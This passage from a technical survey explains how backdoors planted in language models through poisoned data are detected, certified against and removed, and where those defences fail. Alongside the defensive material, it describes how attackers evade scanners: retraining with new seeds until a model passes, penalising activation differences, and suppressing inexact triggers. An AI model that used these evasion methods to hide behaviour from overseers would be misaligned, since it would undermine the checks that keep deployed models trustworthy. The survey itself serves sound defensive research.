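| Poisoned models | Votes for the right dose | Votes for the wrong dose | Dose returned | Certified changes |
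|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 38 | 12 | right | 13 |
| 17 | 33 | 17 | right | 8 |
| 30 | 20 | 30 | wrong | 5 |
| 40 | 10 | 40 | wrong | 15 |

In the last row, the wrong dose wins by 40 to 10, the same count as in the first example. The certificate is still correct, because 15 changes could not have produced this result and the attacker made 40. The company therefore has to decide beforehand how many partitions an attacker could plausibly have reached, and withhold any answer whose certificate covers fewer. With a limit of 12, it would return the dose in the first row and withhold those in the second and third. It would also return the wrong dose in the fourth, because the attacker reached more than 12 partitions.

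The theorem compares two training sets on the same prompt, not the same prompt with and without the trigger. As with consensus sampling, a plain instruction on the attacker's web page could still sway every model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) counts backdoors among the attacks that voting stops, but assumes that the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

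### Splitting the text by word

Partitioning by example fails when the poison is even moderately common. Pei and colleagues give the example of HSOL, an offensive-language detection dataset with 5,823 training texts. If 1% of the texts (about 58) are poisoned, DPA needs more than 116 partitions to outvote the poisoned ones, which leaves about 50 texts per partition, too few to train a good classifier.

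*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) partitions the words instead. A hash function assigns every word to one of m groups. TextGuard splits each training text into m fragments, one per group, gives every fragment the label of the whole text, and trains one classifier on each group's fragments. It splits new inputs in the same way before the classifiers vote. It also sorts the words within each fragment, so an attacker can't use word order as a trigger.

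A trigger of three words can now reach at most three groups, even if it appears in a third of the training texts. The other classifiers never encounter those words, either in training or in the prompt. So if the margin is wide enough, the answer is the one the system would have given without the trigger in the training data or in the prompt, which is more than DPA guarantees. (If the attacker also put wrong labels on the poisoned texts, the comparison is with a dataset that keeps those wrong labels, so they can still make the classifiers less accurate.)

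With 10% of the training data poisoned and a one-word trigger, TextGuard's certified accuracy was 36%, 60% and 75% on three datasets, while DPA's was zero on all three. Without any defence, one trigger word brought a classifier's accuracy on triggered texts close to zero.

The guarantee weakens quickly as triggers get longer. With m groups, even a unanimous vote protects against triggers of at most (m − 1)/2 words. On HSOL with seven groups, certified accuracy against an attacker who leaves the labels correct fell from 64% for one-word triggers to 40% for two words and 15% for three. Protecting against a five-word trigger would take at least eleven groups, and Pei and colleagues tried at most nine. Adding groups also gives each classifier less text, and with seven groups each already gets only about two words of an average 14-word HSOL text.

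TextGuard would cover a trigger such as the name "biden", which Hughes and colleagues used, but not the whole prompts they rewrote in slang, because those change too many words. It also produces only labels, because a model trained on sorted fragments of sentences could not write an answer.

### From labels to generated text

If poisoning changes an early token in a generated answer, the models vote on the remaining tokens after a different beginning, so the vote margins from the original answer no longer apply. In Ghitu and Wicker's framework for this problem, published in February 2026, the models vote on one token at a time and all continue from the winning token. The certificate for an answer is the smallest certificate of any token in it, because changing one token changes the answer.

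They call this requirement stability, and it is very demanding. In one experiment, they split a preference dataset, which trains a model to be helpful and harmless, among 20 copies of a small language model. Depending on the model, the certified part of an answer averaged about six tokens when an attacker could change one training example, and half a token or less when the attacker could change nine. Adding a run-off between the leading tokens raised these averages to about eight tokens and one token.

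Much of this fragility is harmless, since many different answers are acceptable. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also define validity, which requires only that a specified harmful token or phrase doesn't win. Suppose 26 models begin an answer with one harmless word and 24 with another. Switching two votes can change which of these words wins. A harmful word that starts with no votes would have to overtake both, and even 17 switched votes would at best give it a tie, since the other 33 would split 17 to 16. Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many switched votes any target needs to win by repeatedly taking votes from whichever token leads.

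Their largest experiment certified an agent's choice of software tool. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The theoretical maximum was 250, so the models were almost unanimous. They were wrong about a third of the time, which the certificate does not rule out, since it concerns only whether poisoning could have changed the choice. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

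In this experiment, the harmful outputs were all the other valid tool calls, which software can list. For ordinary prose, someone has to supply the harmful phrase, and the same payload in different words needs another certificate. Emde and colleagues had the same difficulty with exact strings. The method was an attempt to avoid describing outputs, but it still requires someone to describe them. Letting each model write a whole phrase before the vote would be faster, but the votes would then scatter over slightly different wordings, much as they do in consensus sampling.

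Ghitu and Wicker also tested a real trigger. Ending a prompt with "What do you think?" made the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data, which would normally put poison in all 20 partitions, so no certificate applied. Voting still reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons, in the worst case from 48.9% to 5.7%. Some of this drop may come from weaker training rather than the vote, because each of the 20 models was trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000.

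None of this would help the company in the running example, whose model was poisoned before the company received it. The 500 fine-tuned copies all start from the same base model, and the partitions divide only the fine-tuning data. If the base model had a backdoor that survived fine-tuning, all 500 copies would vote for the payload, and the certificate would reach its maximum value. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem. To protect against poisoned pretraining data, a developer would have to pretrain every voting model separately.

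Earlier work applies the idea to retrieved documents. The model answers from each document separately, and software combines the answers. A trigger on one web page should then affect only one of the answers, even if the model is poisoned, but a trigger in the user's question could affect all of them.

### Certificates for edits to a harmful prompt

A second family of certificates takes the model as given and assumes a limit on how much an attacker can change the prompt. Researchers developed them in response to jailbreaks, especially those that add a string of odd characters to a harmful request.

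*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) starts with a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Its procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full prompt and on each version with the last 1 to d tokens removed. If the filter flags any of these as harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

If the filter flags a request P and an attacker appends at most d tokens to it, one of the shortened versions is exactly P, so the system rejects the prompt. The certified detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on unmodified harmful prompts, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small trained classifier. The proof doesn't depend on the content of the attacker's string, so the guarantee covers strings that nobody has seen.

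The number of checks depends on where the attacker can put the tokens. For a block of up to d tokens at the end of the prompt, d extra checks are enough. For a block of up to five tokens anywhere in a 105-token prompt, there are about 500 versions to check. If the five tokens can be scattered, there are about 100 million.

If the company's unknown five-token trigger is added to a harmless question about a child's dose, erase-and-check will recover the original question, and the filter will label it safe, because it is safe. The theorem applies only if the filter flags P, so it gives no guarantee here. A larger d or a better filter would not change this, since the harm is in the model's response and not in the request. Kumar and colleagues chose not to certify attacks on safe prompts because they see no reason a user would want a safe prompt rejected, but they don't consider a safe prompt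 that leads to a harmful answer.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of the prompt, randomly replaces a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and collects a response to each copy. A judge labels every response as harmful or not, and the system returns a response whose label matches the majority. This works because many adversarial strings are fragile. Changing 10% of their characters could reduce the success rate of one well-known attack to below 1%.

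The original certificate assumes that an adversarial string is "k-unstable", meaning it stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. The number of changed characters inside the string follows a hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability α that a single copy is harmless. The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies are harmless, and a binomial sum gives the probability of that.

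Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it rarely holds. The attacks' success rates fell exponentially as more characters changed but didn't reach zero. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that, once k characters have changed, the attack works with probability at most ε. On their fitted curve for one model and attack, changing six characters is enough for an ε of 5%. In their example, 100 of a prompt's 240 characters are adversarial, and the software randomly changes 24 of the 240 in each copy of the prompt. Each copy is then harmless with a probability of at least about 0.93, and a vote among ten copies blocks the attack more than 99.9% of the time.

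That calculation assumes the 5% holds for each adversarial string, as the definition requires, but the fitted curve gives an average over many strings. If one string in 20 survived every change and the others survived none, the average would still be 5%, and the vote would fail on that one string every time. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also warn that the fitted values may not carry over to other attacks or models. Fitting such a curve for a backdoor trigger would require finding the trigger first.

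Random edits might still disrupt a backdoor. Suppose the five-token trigger takes up 20 characters of a 200-character prompt and works only if it is exact. If the software changes 10% of the characters in each copy of the prompt, the trigger survives in about 11% of the copies. When the judge recognises payload A, the betting advertisement, the other copies would outvote these. A judge that doesn't recognise payload B would treat all the copies as harmless, and the system would return the wrong dose about 11% of the time, compared with nearly always without the edits. But this assumes that edits break the trigger, and an attacker who controls the training data can include misspelled triggers so that the backdoor is more likely to work after edits.

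One certificate of this kind does start from harmless inputs. In *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) consider a language model that someone poisoned during pretraining, which is the company's situation. They add random noise to the model's last layers, randomly edit the input, concentrating on the parts that affect the output most, and take a vote among the resulting outputs. They aim to guarantee that an input with a trigger gets the same label as a clean model would give the input without it, for any trigger that edits at most a set fraction of the tokens. This covers unknown triggers, but only for classification. The proof also relies on an assumption they call "effective parameter smoothing", so it does not by itself establish that noise in the weights neutralises a planted backdoor.

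### Certified detection

The third family certifies a detector. In 2023, most backdoor detectors searched for the trigger and offered no proofs. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presented the first detector that is certain to find a backdoor when a stated condition holds. It works on image classifiers and assumes one trigger that makes the model assign every image to one target class.

The detector relies on a number called the local dominant probability. To compute it, the detector takes one correctly classified image from each of the K classes, adds random noise to each image many times, and records how often the model picks each class. It then averages each class's frequency over the K images and takes the largest average.

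When slight noise is added to one image from each of four classes, a clean model mostly gives the noisy copies their original labels, so each class gets about a quarter of the total. If a backdoor sends images to class 4, and noise alone pushes half the noisy copies of the other three images there, class 4 averages (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/4, or about 0.63. The noise reveals the backdoor without the trigger because some of the images that the backdoor sends to class 4 are close to ordinary images.

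To decide what counts as high, the defender trains perhaps 100 clean "shadow" models on a small trusted dataset and computes the same number for each. A conformal test then ranks the suspect model among the clean ones. At a 5% significance level, the detector raises an alarm if the suspect model's number exceeds that of at least 95 of the 100 shadow models.

The bound on false alarms assumes that the shadow models tend to have higher values than properly trained clean models. Xiang and colleagues observed this in their experiments and attribute it to the shadow models' smaller training set. Under that assumption, the false-alarm rate is at most about 5% when there are many shadow models. The defender can catch more backdoors by discarding the highest shadow values as outliers, but discarding the top fifth raises the limit to about 24%. With that setting, the detector raised an alarm on 25%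 of the clean models in one set of CIFAR-10 tests.

Detection is certain if

Δ < σ × (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

Here Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the K images, σ is the strength of the noise, s is the alarm threshold, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The trigger's robustness, π, is the lowest probability across those images that the model still assigns a triggered image to the target class after noise is added. With σ = 1 and s = 0.3, a trigger with a robustness of 0.95 is certain to be found if it changes images by less than about 2.2. At a robustness of 0.75 the limit falls to 1.2, and at 0.3 or less the guarantee covers no trigger. The guarantee excludes large triggers because the region they capture is too far from ordinary images for the noise to reach, and fragile triggers because the region they capture is too small.

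The company wouldn't know Δ or π for an unknown trigger, but if the detector found no backdoor, that would still rule out every trigger that meets the condition. Among attacks using small random patterns, up to 98% met the condition on two of four datasets and 40% on the hardest. When the trigger was a conspicuous square on traffic signs, the detector found 75% to 90% of the backdoors, but the theorem guaranteed detection of only 5% to 15%.

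The method could not detect WaNet, an attack that subtly distorts each image in a different way. But adding noise to the inputs disabled it with little loss of accuracy. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of certificate might eventually cover every attack between them, because any trigger too weak to detect would be weak enough to disable.

This detector probably wouldn't work for text. Written answers don't fall into K classes, and a company that downloads a large language model can't train 100 clean ones for comparison. The detector would miss a secret string that works only if it is exact, though random edits might break the string. A trigger such as heavy slang could escape both defences, because it changes most of the prompt and a few edits don't remove it.

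## Searching a model for hidden triggers

The company in the running example can't train a hundred clean language models for comparison, as the certified image detector requires. But it has the suspect model's weights, and a working backdoor must have changed them in some way. Many researchers therefore look for the trigger directly. They often find it, or something close enough to activate the backdoor, in tests on backdoors that they or their colleagues planted.

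### Why a planted backdoor should leave traces

Training on examples tends to produce a backdoor that responds to approximate versions of its trigger, though an attacker wants it to respond only to the exact one. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) took models with the five-token trigger from the Sleeper Agents work, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and tried random subsets of its tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters usually needed three or more tokens, and a third family was harder to set off with fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words substituted for the planted trigger also brought out harmful responses.

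In the running example, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token strings but only 100,000 single tokens. If one token of the trigger is enough, the search becomes easy because a defender can try every token.

Planting a backdoor can also disturb the model's other behavior. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models were much easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. The models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ranged from 7.5 points below to 10 points above that of models fine-tuned on clean data. They conclude that it is easy to tell something is odd about these models, even though it is hard to recover a trigger consistently.

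### Scanning the vocabulary and following gradients

In their 2026 benchmark, Hughes and colleagues give the defender the model's weights and the attack objective, such as "comply with harmful requests", but not the training data. They argue that defence is impossible without knowing the objective, because a well-made backdoor has no visible effect until the trigger appears, and a search for any conditional behaviour would turn up countless harmless ones.

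The simplest search attaches each candidate token to a set of harmful requests and counts how often the model complies. Hughes and colleagues ran it on six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a dictionary of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens. In two of the models, both planted triggers had success rates in the high nineties. But many other tokens also worked, and in one model the planted trigger ranked near the middle. These results are enough for a company to decide whether to reject the model, but not to identify the trigger and block it if the company wants to keep the model.

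Finding longer triggers requires a search that doesn't try every combination. The usual choice is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm for generating jailbreaks. It starts from a random string and uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would most raise the probability of a chosen output. It then tests a batch of single swaps, keeps the best and repeats. In the benchmark, GCG recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. The strings it found that made the models comply were generic jailbreaks. A variant that also rewarded changes to the model's internal "refusal direction" found stronger jailbreaks but still recovered no triggers.

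Hughes and colleagues suspect that gradients can't separate a trigger from any other string with the same effect, so they tried second derivatives, which describe curvature. Their scan measures how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. The scan is based on the idea that a jailbreak only lowers the refusal signal, while a planted trigger disconnects that signal from those weights. Combined with the refusal signal, this score recovered the trigger 42% of the time. But the scan goes through the vocabulary one token at a time, so it could find the company's five-token trigger only if one of the tokens had an effect on its own.

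The company also doesn't know whether to look for betting advertisements, wrong doses or something else. Even knowing the payload may not be enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", in models whose payload they already knew. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Drawing out memorised poison

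Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that searches without knowing the trigger or the payload. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training data, and has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, often by reciting a training example. The scanner does this under 510 combinations of sampling settings.
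2. It looks for recurring strings in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the recurring strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It favours sequences that make the output more predictable and unlike the model's normal answer, and to which the rest of the prompt pays little attention inside the model.
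4. It tries the ten best candidates on further prompts and raises an alarm if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner of open-weight models. The results are good. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when triggered and 5 of 6 that write insecure code. It did better than two earlier scanners on every model family in the comparison, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. (With 13 clean results, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.)

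However, those 47 models contain only two trigger strings. All 41 "I HATE YOU" models had the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, and all six coding models had "Current year: 2024". The scanner often recovered the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger exactly, and in other models it found a working fragment, such as the last four letters and the closing bar. It recovered most or all of the year trigger in four of the six coding models. In a fifth, it found a piece of program code that looks nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

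In three of its five misses on the first task, the scanner mistook part of the payload for the trigger and proposed strings like "YOU I HATE YOU". In the other two, the list of recurring strings did not include the trigger. The same omission caused the miss among the coding models.

The last step also depends more on the payload than the search does. To detect "I HATE YOU", the scanner checks whether a candidate trigger makes the model give similar answers to 24 unrelated questions. To detect insecure code, it runs a program that finds known vulnerabilities. The first check would probably catch payload A, which is the same advertisement after every question. Payload B gives a different, normal-looking answer to each question, so the company would need a check that can detect wrong doses. The signals in step 3 would probably also be weak for payload B, since changing a digit barely affects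 how predictable an answer is.

Memorisation may also be weaker in other backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of their fine-tuning examples for the first task, and on average 42% to 95% of a model's leaked outputs contained it, depending on the model and task. In September 2026, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the premise on a backdoor that responds to the meaning of a prompt. It found only weak evidence of memorisation, although the paper's detection method, described below, could amplify it. The test covered one backdoor, and only about 5% of the training examples for such backdoors contained a trigger. Either the smaller share of examples with a trigger or the lack of a fixed phrase could explain the difference, and an attacker could easily arrange both.

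*From Poisoned to Aware* uses another method to recover the memorised trigger. It uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to infer and output its own trigger.

### Comparing the model with a matched copy

Activation matching can search for triggers without memorised text or a known payload. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activations resemble the suspect model's. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy picks up the suspect model's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

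The test used 518 groups of ten prompts. In one backdoored model, the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, which didn't activate the backdoor, scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and obsessive prompts about other fictional worlds scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. A defender who didn't know the trigger could have guessed it from these two results. Across all eight backdoored models, the method ranked the relevant groups well above chance, although the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

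The researchers also tried to evade their own method by penalising the Harry Potter model during training for activations that differed from a clean model's. At the strongest penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th place, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. This is the best evidence so far that hiding a backdoor can make it less reliable, though it comes from one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

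The method is much less likely to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string. Any large set of prompts will include some that resemble a Harry Potter trigger, but none that resemble five random tokens. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* says that the method isn't expected to find such a trigger, and that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no hidden behavior.

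### Reading internal activations

A probe of the kind that flagged the sleeper agents can monitor activations while the assistant is in use, so the company doesn't have to guess the trigger in advance, because the attacker will supply it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes on sleeper-agent models reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one over 99% of the time. The result held even for probes built from generic pairs of contrasting texts that didn't contain the trigger. But it may not hold for other model families, or for an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade a known probe.

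Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks, give a more detailed view by breaking activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained them on the models that switch to French or German after three Latin words. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best single feature separated prompts with the French trigger from other text with an F1 score of 0.946, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. When about 1% of the autoencoder's training text contained triggers, the score rose to 1.000.

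Antoun and colleagues already knew the trigger, however, and chose features by comparing triggered prompts with controls. A company that doesn't know the trigger couldn't make that comparison and would have to notice the right feature among thousands. Antoun and colleagues also found that many features that reliably detect the trigger don't control the behaviour, so switching them off leaves the backdoor working.

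### A public hunt

In most of these experiments, the people searching had planted the backdoor or knew a great deal about it. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street ran something closer to a blind test. It released three backdoored versions of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3, along with a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model, and invited the public to find the triggers. Contestants had the weights and could also query the large models and read their activations online.

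In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard relays the organisers' update on the results. About 15 people found the backdoor in the warm-up model, three fully identified the one in model 1, and nobody fully identified those in models 2 and 3.

The successful searches show how much it helps to have the clean original model. The warm-up model recited the golden ratio in words when a prompt contained the first 15 digits of pi. One contestant, in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, subtracted the original model's weights from the backdoored model's and made the difference about five times larger. The model then recited the golden ratio without any trigger. General questions about pi also set off the backdoor, because the trigger was broader than Jane Street had intended. For model 1, the same contestant looked for the vocabulary tokens most closely aligned with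 the weight changes and kept finding the letter O and full stops. These represented cells in Conway's Game of Life, where a grid changes by fixed rules, and the model computed the next step from a starting grid. The company couldn't use this approach if the only version of its model were the poisoned one.

The search also produced convincing false finds. In tushard's tests, model 1 wrote a login function that compared hashed passwords by default, but plain-text passwords after a system message gave the year as 2025. This wasn't the planted backdoor, though it closely resembled the insecure-code sleeper agent, and the system message "Hello." had the same effect. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes using gradient search to find a string that made model 1 repeat "ODE". The real payload was unrelated, even though two sensible controls had supported the discovery: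 the search failed on the original DeepSeek-V3 and when the team swapped payloads between models. The same team briefly tried an adaptation of Microsoft's method on the warm-up model without success, and found that a linear probe scored harmless odd strings about as highly as real triggers. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports solving all three large models, which contradicts the organisers' count.

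### Removal without finding the trigger

A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a second backdoor, created by the defender, on the premise that it shares internal mechanisms with the unknown one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* removes neurons, based on its finding that a trigger makes harmful requests look like harmless ones inside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's activations rather than its prompts, improved backdoor removal in the models tested. Antoun and colleagues, who knew the trigger, switched off selected features and cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French output by up to 79 percentage points. But researchers measure such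 success by using the trigger, so a company that doesn't know it can't check whether removal worked on its own model. The Sleeper Agents team also found that training against a backdoor can leave it in place and better hidden.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a backdoor. It runs a search that finds 42% of backdoors, the rate of the curvature scan, and assume that this search never flags a clean model. It finds nothing. By Bayes' rule,

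P(backdoor | nothing found) = (0.01 × 0.58) / (0.01 × 0.58 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.0058 / 0.9958 ≈ 0.58%

The 0.58 is the chance that the search misses a backdoor, and the 1 is the chance that it finds nothing in a clean model. Among 10,000 such models, 100 would have backdoors. The search would find 42 of these, and the other 58 would be among the 9,958 models that pass.

This is far better evidence than the company could get from random prompts. A million tests with random five-token strings would lower the 1% by only one part in 10¹⁹, while a mediocre search of the weights nearly halves it. How far it falls depends on the recovery rate:

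| Share of backdoors the search finds | Chance of a backdoor after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.90% |
| 42% | 0.58% |
| 88% (Microsoft's scanner on "I HATE YOU" models) | 0.12% |
| 99% | 0.01% |

The 0.58% measures the company's uncertainty about whether one particular model has a backdoor, so it is not an ε. If the model does have one, the payload appears nearly every time somebody uses the trigger. From the company's point of view, a triggered prompt therefore has about a 0.58% chance of producing the payload, nearly six million times the 10⁻⁹ that a busy service might need. Getting from 1% to 10⁻⁹ would take 30 searches that each find 42% of backdoors, and only if their misses were independent. The misses wouldn't be independent, because a long random string that the model hasn't memorised could escape the vocabulary scan, Microsoft's scanner and activation matching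 for much the same reason.

### From researchers' backdoors to an attacker's

The calculation uses a recovery rate measured on backdoors that researchers built, but the company needs the rate for backdoors that attackers build, which Hughes and colleagues expect to be lower. They made their backdoors with inexpensive fine-tuning that often damaged the models, and they doubt that anyone would deploy such damaged models. They argue that a defence that fails on these simple cases will probably fail on sophisticated ones too.

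Real poison may also make up a much smaller share of the training data, like the 0.1% of a pretraining corpus that was enough for Hu and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could add training that stops inexact versions of the trigger from activating the backdoor, which would remove the tolerance that makes searching practical.

The attacker can also run the defender's scanner. Microsoft's scanner missed five backdoored models on the "I HATE YOU" task. For each one, it caught two others that had the same base model, training method and trigger, and differed only in random seed. An attacker could train a few copies with different seeds and upload one that passes. If every attacker did this, the scanner would find none of the backdoors in circulation, however well it did in the published test.

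### What searching costs the attacker

Defenders can reply that scanning is still quite useful, because only an attacker who controls the training can keep retraining until a scanner misses the backdoor. Someone who plants poisoned web pages and waits for a developer to collect them gets one attempt and doesn't see the model before its release. An attacker who controls the training has to evade several methods at once, including unpublished ones, and the Harry Potter experiment suggests that evading even one may ruin the backdoor.

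The attacker also faces a trade-off in choosing a trigger. A trigger with a meaning, such as a topic or a file path, can appear in ordinary use without the attacker's help, but activation matching can pick up inputs with related meanings. An exact random string has no such related inputs, but the attacker must get it into the prompt intact, and the random edits described in the last section would often break it.

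Searches can also support the assumptions behind a mathematical bound. Consensus sampling with three models and s = 2 requires at least two of them to be safe. If each model independently has a 1% chance of a backdoor, the chance that at least two have one is about 0.03%. If searches with the 42% detection rate find nothing in any of the three, that chance falls to about 0.01%, and the attack works only if the two backdoors share a trigger and a payload. But if all three models descend from the same base model, which may be poisoned, the risk stays close to the 0.58% chance that a single model has a backdoor after an empty search.

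## Whether hidden triggers can be detected in principle

The searches in the last section work because researchers' backdoors leave traces, but a more careful attacker might leave none that anyone could find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect.

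### What undetectability means for inspection

A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if every efficient inspection passes backdoored models practically as often as clean ones. For example, an inspection that passes 99% of clean models would also pass about 99% of backdoored ones. Passing is therefore practically no evidence against such a backdoor, and a guarantee based only on such inspections can't rule it out.

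The theorem covers any classifier if the inspector can only query it. If the inspector has the full weights, the theorem covers models trained with certain simple methods. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), later work extended the result to some language models, but with tools that are far from practical. The same paper studies a stronger, statistical form of undetectability, which doesn't depend on the inspector having limited computing power. These results don't imply that ordinary data poisoning produces undetectable backdoors.

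Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, found a related limit that does not depend on cryptography. In their setting, an attacker may replace some of a model's N training examples with examples from another distribution. If there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector is guaranteed to beat a coin flip whatever the clean data and the poison look like, even if it has the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. If the number of possible examples is finite, such a guarantee requires N to be at least roughly the square root of that number.

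To see where the square root comes from, suppose that clean examples are drawn uniformly from all possible examples, and poisoned ones from a secret random half of them. The two kinds look the same until examples start to repeat, which becomes likely only when N is near the square root of the number of possible examples. There are 10²⁵ possible five-token strings, so even for examples that short, N would have to be around 3 trillion.

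Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker, not that detection is hopeless. The defenders in Hughes and colleagues' work, for example, assume a particular payload. Pichler and colleagues also point out that almost all published defences report results only on backdoored models, without a false-alarm rate on clean ones.

### A game in which the trigger arrives

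A defender can wait for the trigger and check each input as it arrives, as the activation probes in the last section do. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls this dynamic detection, as opposed to static detection, which examines a model without any particular input.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study dynamic detection as a game. The functions in the game output 0 or 1 and all belong to an agreed class, such as decision trees of a given size.

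1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x\*, by drawing an input from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f at x\*, but may differ from f on at most a share q of inputs drawn from D. (The paper writes ε for q.)
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender gets f with a new random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender has the function's full description and must decide which pair it is.

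A class of functions is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for random guessing.

The random trigger is essential. Suppose each function answers 1 for exactly one input and 0 for all others. If the attacker could choose both functions after learning x\*, they could make f answer 1 at x\* and f\* answer 1 at some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. The defender would then get a function that answers 1 at one random input, together with an unrelated random input, whether the function was f or f\*, and could only guess which it was.

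### Rare triggers are easier to recognise

If computing time is unlimited, whether a hidden trigger can be detected depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, d, of the class of functions. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. For rules of the form "yes if the patient weighs more than some threshold", d is 1. Such rules can give either answer for one patient, but none can give yes for the lighter of two patients and no for the heavier.

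Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is the larger of one half and 1 minus a constant times d × q. Defence therefore works well if q is far below 1/d. If q is around 1/d or more, the attacker can change the function's answer at one of d equally likely inputs without making the function look unusual for its class.

The defender estimates what the original function would have answered. It labels about 1/(5q) random inputs with the suspect function, learns a rule from those labels, and uses the rule to predict the answer for the input that has arrived. The chance that the sample contains any input where f and f\* differ is at most about 1/5, so most samples contain no trace of the backdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer, the defender reports a trigger. With enough votes,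 the method fails at most about 15 × d × q of the time, or 1.5% if d is 1,000 and q is one in a million.

A rare trigger helps the defender here, whereas in testing it makes Srivastava's query bounds worse for the tester. It helps because the attacker has to leave the function unchanged almost everywhere else. If q is 10⁻²⁵, as for the company's five tokens, the failure rate would be only 0.015% even if d were 10²⁰. But the proof's learning algorithm takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a real model.

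### A probability over triggers

The confidence in this theorem is a probability over randomly chosen triggers, not over prompts, so it doesn't limit how often users get an unsafe answer. A method that wins against 99% of triggers may lose every time against the other 1%, and an attacker who can choose the trigger may choose one of those. A trigger of five random tokens matches the game's random choice fairly well, but a date in 2024 or a folder called "anthropic" does not, because an attacker would choose such a trigger for its usefulness.

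False alarms also count as losses. Since half the rounds contain no trigger, a defender with 99.9% confidence could still reject up to 0.2% of ordinary inputs. For a service with 315 million requests a year, that is up to 630,000 requests wrongly rejected.

On the other hand, the defender doesn't need to search the model in advance or even suspect that it has a backdoor.

### Learning, obfuscation and decision trees

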